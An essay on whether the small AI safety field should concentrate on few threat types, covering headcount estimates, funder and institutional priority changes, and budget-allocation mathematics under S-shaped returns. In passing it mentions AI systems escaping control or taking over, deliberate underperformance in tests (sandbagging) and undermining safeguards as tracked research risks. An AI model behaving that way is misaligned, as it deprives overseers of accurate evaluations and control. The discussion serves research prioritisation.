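# Dilution of effort and critical mass in AI safety: whether a small field should spread across many threats

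## The dilution argument and the field it concerns

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. An AI system might pursue goals that nobody gave it and escape human control. A terrorist might use one to build a biological weapon, a criminal group might use one to attack hospitals over the internet, and a small circle of people might use one to take power and keep it. Each such class of harm is a *threat type*. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 by one count, so it has to decide how many threat types to work on at once.

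The *dilution argument* is that a small field that divides its people and money among many types of threat leaves each effort too small to succeed, and would do more good by picking a few. The argument is hard to assess, partly because it sounds like common sense and partly because it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

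1. The resources of AI safety, its people and its money, are small compared with the number of threat types.
2. Efforts against different threat types need separate resources, so that a person or a dollar spent on one does little for the others.
3. Each effort has a minimum scale, below which it achieves little or nothing.
4. If the field spreads its resources evenly, most efforts fall below their minimum scale.
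5. Therefore the field should concentrate on a few threat types.

The vocabulary can be illustrated by a village with twelve volunteers and a hand-worked fire pump that needs four people. Economists call what the village gets for its volunteers' time the *returns* on that time, and what one more volunteer adds the *marginal return*. The first three volunteers add nothing, because the pump does not run until the fourth joins. The fifth lets somebody rest, and by the tenth the extra person mostly gets in the way. Such returns are *S-shaped*, meaning they increase at first and past some point diminish, with each further person adding less than the one before. Four is the pump's *critical mass*, loosely the size below which a group achieves much less per person. Researchers have also tried to measure critical mass for scientific teams.

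Suppose the village faces five types of threat besides fire, including flood and landslide, and each of the six needs a crew of four. If the village sends two volunteers to each, it is protected against none of them. If it sends four to each of three dangers, it covers those three and leaves the others open. If it sends all twelve to the pump, eight of them are nearly useless. So even in a case built to favour the argument, concentration can go too far, and the right number of dangers to cover depends on the number of volunteers.

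The argument depends on the details of the example. If one person on night watch already spots some trouble and a second spots only a little more, returns diminish from the first volunteer, and a watch of one is worth having. The second premise also fails for a radio operator on whom all six crews rely, because her work helps against every danger at once.

Headcounts and budgets bear on the first premise, and work on one threat type that also helps with another bears on the second. The third is the main empirical question. Three kinds of research bear on it: studies of how output changes with the size of a group, figures for what an effort must spend before it has any result, and records of how whole fields fared as they grew. The fourth premise is then arithmetic. With *R* workers, *n* threat types and a minimum scale of *m* workers for each, an even spread fails when *R*/*n* is less than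 *m*. A headcount gives only *R*. Past projects are little help in estimating *m*, since the Apollo programme employed around 400,000 people and Newton arrived at the law of gravitation more or less alone.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on two more conditions. First, somebody has to know which threat types to keep, because a well-staffed effort against the wrong danger protects nobody. The relevant evidence is how far experts agree on the main threat and how good their forecasts are. Second, the total effort has to be fixed, or nearly so. If the village can recruit, it can add people instead of covering fewer threats.

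### Four levels at which effort can spread

Effort can be spread thin at four nested levels. A *team* can divide its members among several projects. Researchers on one *research agenda*, a programme of work built around one question or method, can divide into many small teams. Researchers on one *threat type* can divide among several agendas. The *whole field* can divide among threat types, and the dilution argument concerns this last division.

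The distinction between levels matters because most of the evidence comes from the lower ones. If laboratories of two people turned out to do poor work, that would be a reason to merge laboratories but not to drop biological misuse as a concern, since a field could cover every threat type with one decent-sized team each. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that focusing on one threat type makes teams large enough. A field could do that and still split its people among fifty teams, each below critical mass.

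### How many people work in the field

The best-documented count of people at AI safety organisations gives about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. For 2025 it gives about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

These numbers are rough. The compiler found organisations using an AI search tool, then estimated how many people at each worked on safety from its website, LinkedIn presence and published output. Readers pointed out errors in both directions. The method misses academics who do safety research outside safety organisations, most Chinese institutes, and much of the work inside AI companies. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, which several readers thought low. Other errors inflate the count. One group appears twice, and a member of a Cambridge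 centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Each revision had raised the figures for past years, so one reader estimated that the true total might be 50% higher, or even double.

These revisions also affect the apparent growth. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 was fewer than 50 in the 2022 edition and more than 100 in the 2025 edition. Some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 therefore comes from a wider search, though exactly how much is unknown.

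The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Extrapolating the compiler's fitted growth rates (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for the rest) for another year gives a total of a little under 1,400. A separate project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and labelled 744 as AI safety in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. Its makers could retrieve the text of 954 of the 2026 papers, and only 150 of those had an identifiable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The search could have missed credits deep in an appendix, so 150 is a lower bound, but it supports the complaint that counts based on organisations leave out people who work on AI safety.

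Training fellowships expect to produce another 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the total 2025 headcount. Most of them are junior, and not all will stay. Funding has also risen, so experienced researchers who can supervise others are probably scarcer now than money.

### Why an average is not a distribution

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas and expected to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months. An even split would give each area about $1.9 million. Dividing the 600 technical FTEs in the 2025 count equally among the same areas would give each about 29 people. Without a value for the minimum scale, we can't tell whether 29 is too few.

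Open Philanthropy was not going to divide the money evenly among the areas anyway. It starred the eight it was especially eager to fund, put a dagger on three for which it set a high bar, and left the other ten unmarked. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million, so one large grant could exceed twice the average for an area. The funder was also prepared to spend substantially more if it received good proposals, and it acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew.

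Other figures for the field are just as lopsided. The conference dataset sorts its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 into 17 subdomains. The mean is 137 papers per subdomain, but the median is 45, and four subdomains hold nearly three quarters of the papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has 657. AI control, the study of how to constrain and monitor a model that may be working against its developers, has 9. Biological risk has 3, but this count is a poor measure of the whole effort because machine-learning conferences are an odd place to look for such work. In the technical headcount of organisations, the average entry has about nine people, but 39 of the 70 entries have five or fewer, and the largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, has 50.

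The average size of an effort can hide a few that are easily large enough, in which case the field has already concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. It can also hide many tiny ones, and the worry about critical mass applies to those whatever the average is.

The 21 areas also illustrate the confusion of levels. They are research agendas, and nearly all of them address one threat type, so the list does not show that the field is chasing 21 threats at once. Open Philanthropy explained that it was chiefly concerned with misalignment, the possibility that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. A partial exception is the area on making models forget dangerous knowledge, such as virology, which would also help against misuse. Dividing the 1,100 FTEs evenly among four broad threat types (loss of control, biological misuse, cyberattack and concentration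 of power) gives 275 each, and the fourth premise then requires a minimum scale above 275. The true shares are unknown because the count sorts people by method and type of organisation, not by the threat they work on.

### Who has made the argument

Parts of the argument are easier to find in print than the whole. An early example is *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), a profile of an Oxford researcher studying how the field should set its priorities. Kumar wrote that "with limited funding and too few researchers, trade-offs in research are inevitable," which is the first premise almost word for word. The third premise is missing, since one can want priorities without believing in a minimum scale. Cotton-Barratt's project set out to model the value of extra resources in AI safety on the assumption of diminishing marginal returns, under which the first people on a problem add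 the most value and no effort is too small to count. His colleague Seb Farquhar noted from funding data of the time that strategy, outreach and policy had failed to keep pace with the rest of the field. He wanted more people to work in those areas, which is advice to fill gaps.

In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage complained of "too little safety and security 'butter'" on too much "bread", meaning AI development and deployment. The dilution argument is about dividing effort among types of threat, while Brundage was counting companies, AI systems and products. He argued that these multiply faster than the people who make them safe, despite new talent and investment. A field that dropped every threat type but one would still have all those companies to cover.

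Brundage did consider concentrating effort by merging AI development into fewer projects, perhaps an international laboratory modeled on CERN, but he was not sure it would work. Fewer projects might reduce competition and innovation, or might cede leadership to authoritarian countries. Legal and political barriers might block the merger. A merged project might also advance so quickly that the faster pace cancelled out the gain from having safety staff in one place. This last doubt does not apply to merging work on different types of threat, which shows how much the two claims differ in practice.

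*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, that included a question about the field's mistakes. Nine said the field relied too much on theoretical argument, and eight thought it too insular. Fewer mentioned poor messaging, closeness to the leading AI companies, deference to a few prominent thinkers, and the neglect of public outreach and policy. Spreading effort over too many threats was not among the reported themes. Two of the eight who called the field insular thought colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists' concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power, which suggests they wanted the field to take more threats seriously, not fewer. The interviews are weak evidence of what practitioners think, because the experts were hand-picked and raised whatever came to mind, and the absence of a complaint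 is even weaker evidence that practitioners don't share it.

The same interviews are more informative about which threats respondents took seriously. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others emphasized extreme inequality or a collapse of trust in institutions such as banks and courts. Such a group could agree that the field should concentrate its effort but disagree about which threats to concentrate on.

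### Two institutions that shortened their lists

In 2025 two prominent bodies dropped subjects from their lists of AI threats and publicly explained why. Did either act on the dilution argument?

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Meyer (2025) described the original remit as security risks, such as AI-designed chemical or biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system, with a partial focus on social harms like misinformation and bias. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a UK government press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would study the most serious risks and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

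Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained his reasons more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, already dealt with bias. He added that over the previous 18 months AI systems had grown markedly more capable in areas that matter for national security. He did not mention the size of the institute's teams or say that they were too small for the number of subjects they covered. His remark about other programmes comes closest, but it is an argument against duplicating work, which applies however large the teams are.

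The UK government used the same announcement to launch a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the interior ministry on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle still included loss of control among the risks, writing that they might come "from the models themselves". The institute thus dropped one group of subjects and took on another, while Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worried that the government was turning from safety towards national security.

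Two months later, OpenAI revised the list of risks in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy under which it tests new models for dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards they need before release. In the beta version, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

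To be tracked, a risk now has to meet five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI. It must be severe, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. And the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI added that many of its problems call for solutions at the level of society. OpenAI moved nuclear risks to a second list, "Research Categories", because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also put two forms of autonomy on that list because the threat models were not yet mature. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and the undermining of safeguards bring the second list to five entries. OpenAI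 therefore went from four categories under the old framework to eight under the new one, at two levels of attention.

Minimum scale is not among the five criteria. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which may or may not refer to scarce staff. In a footnote to the framework itself, OpenAI explains that it set a high bar for severity so that the gravest risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This treats attention as limited, and so grants something like the first premise. But it is an argument for dividing attention in proportion to risk, which makes sense whether or not small efforts are useless. Under the Research Categories, OpenAI chose to continue modest work on risks it was not ready to track in full, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in a minimum scale.

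Critics objected to the choice of threats. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be reclassifying persuasion from a core risk to a broader issue for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi regretted the loss of the category, which other companies' frameworks had never included. He thought that defending only against dangers one can already describe in detail was a doomed strategy.

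## When splitting a budget helps and when it hurts

Mathematicians have studied a general form of the village's problem, in which someone must allocate a fixed budget among several uses and the return on each use depends on how much it gets. The best plan may be to fund every use, only one, or an intermediate number that grows with the budget, depending mostly on how returns change as funding increases.

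### The allocation problem

Take a field with a budget *B*, which may count money or people. It spends *x*₁ on the first threat, *x*₂ on the second and so on. A function *f* turns effort into benefit, so that *f*(*x*) is, for now, the fraction of a threat that an effort of size *x* removes. Each threat also has a weight *w*, which is how much it would be worth to remove that threat completely. A likely and catastrophic threat has a large weight, and an unlikely or milder one has a small weight. The planner's task is to make

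*w*₁*f*(*x*₁) + *w*₂*f*(*x*₂) + …

as large as possible, where no *x* is negative and the *x*'s add up to no more than *B*.

Adding the terms assumes that work on one threat does nothing for another and that the risks do not multiply together. The planner decides once and cannot learn along the way. The curve *f* is the same for every threat, although some threats surely need larger efforts than others. Even with these simplifications, the formula is enough to test whether a field should concentrate just because it is small.

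### Returns that only diminish or only increase

Suppose first that returns diminish from the first worker onwards. If one more person would add three units of benefit on cyberattacks and two on biological misuse, moving somebody from biology to cyber gains about one unit. Each such move lowers the marginal return in cyber and raises it in biology, so the gap narrows until no further move helps. The best split therefore equalises weighted marginal returns (*w* times the slope of *f*) across all the threats that get any workers. A threat gets none only if its first worker would add less than the last worker adds elsewhere.

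Engineers call the procedure water-filling, because water poured into a basin with an uneven floor covers the deepest part first and then rises to a common level. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses this method to divide a fixed budget among the phases of a task that language models carry out. When the threats are equally important and have the same returns curve, the floor is flat and an even split is best, however small the budget. So if returns diminish throughout, a field's small size alone is not a reason to concentrate on fewer threats.

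With increasing returns, moving a person from the smaller effort to the larger one raises the total benefit. It also widens the gap between them, so the next transfer gains more, and the planner should continue until one threat has everything. If benefit grew with the square of effort, 200 people on one threat would produce 40,000 units, while two groups of 100 would produce 20,000 in total. Concentrating is better even when the two threats are equally important and the planner has to toss a coin to choose between them.

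Returns might keep increasing over the entire range that a small field can afford, though they must stop increasing eventually because nobody can remove more than the whole threat. In *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, Srivastava and Bullo (2011) considered a security guard who must divide a shift among several camera feeds and whose accuracy on each feed rises along an S-shaped curve. They found that if the whole shift is too short to reach the point where a feed's returns stop increasing, the best plan gives that feed either the whole shift or none of it. For AI safety, this would be the strongest case for picking a single threat.

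### S-shaped returns

A convenient S-shaped curve is

*f*(*x*) = *x*² / (*x*² + *k*²),

where *k* is a constant that sets the scale. It belongs to a family called Hill functions, which marketing analysts use to relate advertising to sales. *Estimating Media Mix Models with Demand-Marketing Interactions* (2026) gives the general form, with any positive exponent in place of the 2. Up to an exponent of 1, returns diminish from the outset. Above 1, they first increase.

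The *efficient scale* is the amount of effort that gives the most benefit per worker. Here benefit per worker is *f*(*x*)/*x* = *x*/(*x*² + *k*²). Its slope is (*k*² − *x*²)/(*x*² + *k*²)², which is positive below *k* and negative above it, so the efficient scale is *k*. At that scale, *k* workers remove half the threat, an average of 1/(2*k*) of it per worker.

Returns stop increasing well before that, at *k*/√3, or about 0.58*k*. Between the two points, each newcomer adds less than the one before but more than the average so far, so the average keeps rising. A team can therefore be past the stage of increasing returns and still be smaller than its efficient size.

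Now let *k* be 100 FTEs and suppose there are five threats, each with a weight of 1. These numbers, like all the others in the worked examples here, are invented for illustration and are not estimates for AI safety. The table gives the total benefit, out of a possible 5, when the field divides its people equally among one to five threats.

| Threats funded | 100 FTEs | 200 FTEs | 500 FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
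| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.50 |

At 100 FTEs the dilution argument is right: covering all five threats yields a benefit of 0.19, compared with 0.50 for covering one. At 200 the best plan covers two threats, and covering all five is still worse than covering one. At 500 the ranking is the reverse of the one at 100. Covering all five yields more than two and a half times as much as covering one, because the last 400 people on a single threat raise its benefit only from 0.50 to 0.96.

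The best entry in each column also beats every unequal split. The average contribution per worker can't exceed 1/(2*k*), which is 0.005 here, so total output is at most 0.50 for 100 people, 1.00 for 200, and 2.50 for 500. Each of the best entries reaches this limit because every threat it funds is exactly at efficient scale.

### When to add another threat

Most budgets are not a neat multiple of *k*, so the planner needs a rule for when the next threat is worth adding. If *n* threats each get *B*/*n*, the total benefit is

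*nB*² / (*B*² + *n*²*k*²).

Moving to *n* + 1 threats raises this total when

(*n* + 1)(*B*² + *n*²*k*²) > *n*(*B*² + (*n* + 1)²*k*²).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives *B*² > *n*(*n* + 1)*k*², so among equal splits, covering the extra threat helps when the budget exceeds *k*√(*n*(*n* + 1)).

With *k* at 100, the second threat becomes worthwhile at 141 FTEs, the third at 245, the fourth at 346 and the fifth at 447. The square root is always a little less than *n* + ½. Dividing the budget by the efficient scale and rounding to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of one, therefore nearly always gives the right number of threats.

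Rounding up means some good plans leave every effort below efficient scale. With 150 people, two teams of 75 yield 0.72 and one team of 150 yields 0.69. A planner who treated 100 as a strict minimum would not start a second team until the budget reached 200 people. With 199 people, that planner's single team would produce 0.80, while two teams of 99 and 100 would produce almost 1.00. The fourth premise of the dilution argument, that an even spread fails when *R*/*n* is less than *m*, is therefore too strict if *m* means efficient scale. It is accurate only if efforts below *m* achieve next to nothing.

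Srivastava and Bullo concluded that when the curves and weights are identical, the best plan divides the budget equally among some number of items and gives nothing to the rest. The example is consistent with this. Putting 100 of the 145 people on one threat and 45 on a second gives 0.67, compared with 0.68 for a single team and 0.69 for two equal teams.

The rule is hard for a growing field to follow. At 141 FTEs it assigns everyone to the first threat, but at 142 it moves 71 of them to a second. Researchers who have spent years on one subject don't switch that quickly. A real field would probably keep the first team intact and build the second from new recruits, accepting a less effective allocation in the meantime.

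The steepness of the curve and the weights matter as well as *k*. If the exponent is 4 instead of 2, small efforts are closer to worthless, and efficient scale rises from 100 to about 132. A second threat is then worth adding only once the budget reaches 193, and with 500 people it is better to cover four threats (2.84) than five (2.50). With an exponent of 1.5, the second threat is worth adding at a budget of only 88.

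If the exponent is again 2 and one of two threats is four times as important as the other, the less important one is not worth funding until the budget reaches about 267 FTEs, even if the planner can divide people unequally. The case for concentrating a budget of 200 FTEs on one threat would then rest on both the threshold and the difference in importance, so someone who disputed the fourfold ratio could reject the conclusion while accepting everything about minimum scale.

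### Concentration with no threshold at all

A small budget can favour concentration even when any amount of effort does some good. Let the benefit from threat *i* be *w*ᵢ ln(1 + *x*ᵢ/*c*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *c* is a constant. This benefit has no upper limit, so it is no longer a fraction of the threat. The marginal return, *w*ᵢ/(*c* + *x*ᵢ), falls from the first worker onwards, so there is no critical mass.

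Suppose four threats have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 (again invented) and *c* is 50. The first worker on the top threat adds 0.010, the first on the second threat adds 0.006, and the first on either of the others adds 0.002. So the first 33 or so people should go to the top threat, until its marginal return drops to 0.006. After that, the top two threats share any additional people. The two minor threats get their first workers only when the budget passes 300 people.

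| Weight of threat | Budget 60 | Budget 300 | Budget 600 | Budget 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 350 | 3,050 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 100 | 190 | 1,810 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 570 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 570 |

With 60 people, an even split would lose about a third of the attainable benefit (0.26 instead of 0.40), while putting everyone on the top threat would lose less than 2%. With 600 people, the even split would lose about 14% and the single threat about 20%. The larger budget alone makes an even split better than putting everyone on one threat.

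As the budget grows, each threat's share of it approaches that threat's weight. In the limiting case of pure logarithmic returns, *w*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, each doubling of spending on a threat adds the same benefit, which may be roughly true of research. Spending is then proportional to weight at every budget, so a threat with a tenth of the weight gets a tenth of the money whether the field has ten people or ten thousand. Every threat gets some funding, because the marginal return grows without limit as spending on a threat approaches zero.

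Two people could therefore agree that a field of 60 should mostly ignore the minor threats, but for different reasons. One thinks that small efforts fail, while the other thinks that they work but that the same people would do more good on the main threat. They would disagree if the threats were equally important. The first, who assumes the S-shaped curve, would have a small field pick one threat and drop the others, whereas the second, who assumes the logarithmic formula, would split a budget of any size equally among them.

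The two people would also react differently to a volunteer who will work on a minor threat or not at all. On the S-shaped curve with *k* at 100, a group of ten such volunteers removes about 1% of a threat, a fifth of what ten people contribute in a team of 100. On the logarithmic curve, those ten get the highest marginal returns the minor threat offers. Only the first person is making the dilution argument as its third premise states it, while the second is making an ordinary argument for setting priorities, which needs weights but no minimum scale.

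### What mathematicians have proved about S-shaped returns

Udell and Boyd (2014) give the fullest treatment of the mathematics in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*. They call S-shaped curves sigmoidal and include curves with only increasing or only diminishing returns as special cases, so all the shapes above fall under one problem. They list uses for it in auction bidding, election campaigns and sharing network capacity, where a video call is nearly worthless until it gets a certain amount of bandwidth.

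They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof allows many constraints, but Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, showed that the problem is NP-hard even when the only constraint is a single budget to divide among activities with S-shaped returns.

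Splitting a budget is harder when returns are S-shaped, because the planner has to decide which threats to fund at all. With diminishing returns, a planner can start with any allocation and improve it one worker at a time. With S-shaped returns, that method can get stuck, because adding one worker to an unstaffed threat may achieve little even if a whole team would achieve a lot. In the extreme case, work on a threat yields nothing until the team reaches a fixed size, and then yields the full benefit. The task then becomes the *knapsack problem* of choosing which items to pack when they don't all fit.

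Suppose effort A needs 60 people and is worth 0.7, while efforts B and C each need 50 and are worth 0.5. A is worth the most per person. With 60 people, the field should fund A. With 100, it should drop A and fund B and C, for a total of 1.0. With 110, it should fund A and either B or C, for 1.2. As the budget grows, the best plan may therefore drop the effort worth the most per person and later restore it, rather than only adding new efforts.

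Udell and Boyd's own method replaces each S-shaped curve with the lowest curve of diminishing returns that lies on or above it. For the curve in the worked example, this is a straight line from zero to the point at efficient scale, followed by the original curve. The problem is easy to solve with these replacement curves, and the answer is an upper limit on what any plan can achieve. If that limit is too far above what an actual plan achieves, the method divides the set of possible plans into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation for each. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

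This rarely happens in practice when there are few constraints. Udell and Boyd give a bound on the error of the simple substitute, which depends on the number of constraints and on how far the curves depart from diminishing returns, but not on how many activities share the budget. For five threats with *k* at 100, the gap between the line and the curve is never more than about 0.07, so filling threats one by one to efficient scale, and giving the remainder to the next, loses at most that much benefit compared with the perfect plan. In one of their tests, a bidder with a fixed budget faced 36 goods, and the method came within 0.01 of the optimum after solving 17 easy problems. Nearly every good in the solution got either enough money to be past the steep part of its curve or none at all. Udell and Boyd considered this typical of allocation problems, where the best plan uses the steep part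 fully "or gives up on the coordinate entirely".

AI safety has few enough options that an ordinary computer can check every combination. Five threats can be combined in only 32 ways, and Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas in about two million. The mathematics does show that, under S-shaped returns, token efforts are usually a mistake. The exception is when the budget is so small that every available effort is a token one.

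Advertising theorists reached a similar result earlier, for spending spread over time instead of over threats. Feinberg (1992) recounts in *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models* that Maurice Sasieni's 1971 work implied that a company whose advertising has diminishing returns should spend at a constant rate. If the response is S-shaped and the company can't afford to advertise at efficient scale all the time, it does better to alternate between spending at that scale and spending nothing.

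In the worked example, a funder who paid 50 people every year would get a benefit of 0.20 a year. By saving for one year and paying 100 people the next, it would get 0.50 every second year, or 0.25 a year. A small budget can therefore be a reason to concentrate spending in some years. In Sasieni's theory the company should alternate infinitely fast, which Feinberg pointed out is impossible. Alternating is also a problem for a research field because people laid off every other year would find other careers.

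### The budget, the weights and *k*

To apply this, anyone making the dilution argument needs to give the budget, the weights and *k*. The published fragments of the argument seldom give all three. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave a budget and used stars and daggers as crude weights, but it gave no minimum scale for any area.

Whether a funder should split its budget depends on the whole field's spending, even if the funder controls only a small part of it. Suppose other people already pay for 60 workers on one threat and *k* is 100. A funder that adds 40 workers raises the benefit there from 0.26 to 0.50. The same 40 on an untouched threat would yield 0.14. If the first threat already had 300 workers, the extra 40 would add only 0.02, and the untouched threat would be a much better choice. A funder that looks only at its own grants might correctly conclude that it should specialise,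 but it can't tell from those grants which threat to specialise in.

For the field as a whole, the switching rule gives the number of threats to cover for a given headcount and *k*. With the 1,100 FTEs counted in 2025, four threat types of equal weight, and the same curve as before, the field should cover all four if *k* is below about 318, three if it is between 318 and 449, two if it is between 449 and 778, and only one if it is higher. A *k* of 200 would have justified covering only two threats with the 400 FTEs counted in 2022, but it justifies covering all four with 1,100. Even if the true growth was smaller, the comparison shows how quickly the case for covering fewer threats can stop holding if *k* doesn't change.

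The weights can override all of this, as the fourfold ratio did above, and people who study AI risk disagree about them. *k* is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. Advertisers have been trying to measure the equivalent quantity for decades, with discouraging results, even though they have frequent sales figures and can vary their spending. *Aggregate Advertising Models* (Little, 1979) reported that sales can respond to steady advertising along either a diminishing-returns or an S-shaped curve, and that the available models often contradicted one another. Feinberg cited a 1980 review that found little evidence against diminishing returns.

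More data and newer methods have not settled the question. *Your MMM is Broken* (2024) warns that different parameter values for a Hill function can produce effectively the same curve, especially when the data cover a limited range of spending. An analyst could then fit the observed sales well and still be wrong about the scale at which advertising starts to work. In a test reported in *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026), a misspecified model even predicted held-out sales better than the correct model did, explaining 93% of the variation compared with 90%.

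Some evidence suggests that thresholds exist where people have trouble seeing them. In *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited*, Vakratsas, Feinberg and colleagues (2004) compared seven models of how advertising affects market share, using ten years of data on 26 brands of sport utility vehicle and 16 brands of minivan. In the model that fit best in both markets, advertising has no effect below a threshold, which shifts with conditions such as the number of competitors. The plain diminishing-returns model ranked sixth for sport utility vehicles and last for minivans. They found no threshold in a third market, liquid laundry detergent.

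Vakratsas and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had missed thresholds because they mostly examined mature products, whose makers had already learned by trial and error to spend enough. A survey of today's AI safety organisations could miss a threshold in the same way. If groups too small to achieve anything have already closed or merged, the small groups that remain would make being small look less risky than it is.

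## How large a research team needs to be

Nobody has measured *k* for AI safety, but researchers have measured how the quality and quantity of research in other subjects vary with group size. Although their results concern teams rather than whole threat types, they are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether research has a minimum scale.

### A model built on pairs of colleagues

The mathematician Ralph Kenna and the physicist Bertrand Berche tried to define critical mass exactly. In *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), they borrowed a method from statistical physics that predicts a material's behaviour from the average interaction between its particles.

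Take a group of *N* researchers. Each contributes *a* on average, an amount that depends on talent, teaching duties, equipment and so on. Each pair of colleagues who work with or talk to each other adds a further *b*. Since *N* people form ½*N*(*N* − 1) pairs, the strength of the group is

*S* = *Na* + ½*N*(*N* − 1)*b*.

Four people form 6 pairs and eight people form 28, so doubling the group more than quadruples the number of links. Kenna and Berche define a group's quality as its strength per person, *s* = *S*/*N*, which here is *a* + ½(*N* − 1)*b*. Quality therefore rises linearly with group size, and total strength grows faster than group size, because each new member adds a link to every existing member.

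Nobody can keep up a useful exchange with an unlimited number of colleagues. Kenna and Berche suppose that above a certain size, *N*_c, a group breaks into subgroups. If there are *n* subgroups with an average of *M* members, and each pair of subgroups adds *c*, the strength becomes

*S* = *Na* + ½*N*(*M* − 1)*b* + ½*n*(*n* − 1)*c*.

As the group grows further, *M* stays about the same, so each person gains no more close colleagues. Quality still rises if the subgroups help one another, but more slowly, and hardly at all if *c* is small. On a graph of quality against size, the line bends at *N*_c, which Kenna and Berche call the *upper critical mass*. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, later compared it to the Dunbar number, the psychologist Robin Dunbar's proposed limit of about 150 stable relationships per person.

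The *lower critical mass*, *N*_k, answers a question about hiring. Suppose a discipline gets money for one more researcher. Should the newcomer join a large group or a smaller one? Write quality as *a*₁ + *b*₁*N* below the bend and *a*₂ + *b*₂*N* above it. The two lines meet at

*N*_c = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/(*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Strength is quality times *N*, so each extra person adds strength at a rate of *a*₁ + 2*b*₁*N* below the bend and *a*₂ + 2*b*₂*N* above it. The first rate is higher when *N* is greater than (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/[2(*b*₁ − *b*₂)]. This threshold is *N*_k, and it equals half of *N*_c. A newcomer therefore adds more strength to a group between *N*_k and *N*_c than to a large group, but less to a group below *N*_k.

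The lower critical mass, *N*_k, is best read as a rule for deciding where to place the next recruit. Kenna and Berche describe groups below it as vulnerable to extinction, but their derivation doesn't address survival, and they did not follow any group over time. They cite a study of co-authorship networks in condensed matter physics, in which teams of more than about 20 people differed in endurance from smaller ones. However, they matched that figure to their upper critical mass for physics, about 25, not the lower one.

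### Estimates from British statisticians

To estimate these quantities, Kenna and Berche needed a quality score for many groups of different sizes. They based it on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels sorted each university's research in each subject into five grades. The English funding council then paid for work in the top three grades in the ratio 7:3:1, and paid nothing for the two lowest. Kenna and Berche used the same weights to give each group a score out of 100.

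A "group" here means the staff one university submitted in one subject. Most were permanent academics, though some were postdocs, and a few submissions drew on several departments. A group is therefore more like a small department than a laboratory with one leader.

*Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) examined research groups in statistics and operational research. It covered 30 submissions with 389 people in total, and the groups ranged from 2 to 30 people. Kenna and Berche left out the largest, a joint submission from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities, because they doubted that it was one cohesive group. For the other 29, they estimated that the bend came at 17.4 ± 5.6 people, and so put the lower critical mass at 9 ± 3.

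In the fitted model, quality per head is 15 + 1.9*N* for a group of *N* people below the bend and about 51 above it. A group's strength is its quality per head times its size. Two separate groups of 8 each have a quality of 30.2, for a combined strength of about 483. Merging them into one group of 16 raises quality to 45.4 and strength to about 726, an increase of 50%. Links between colleagues account for more than 60% of the merged group's strength. Merging two groups of 20 gains nothing, because both are already above the bend and their total strength is about 2,040 either way.

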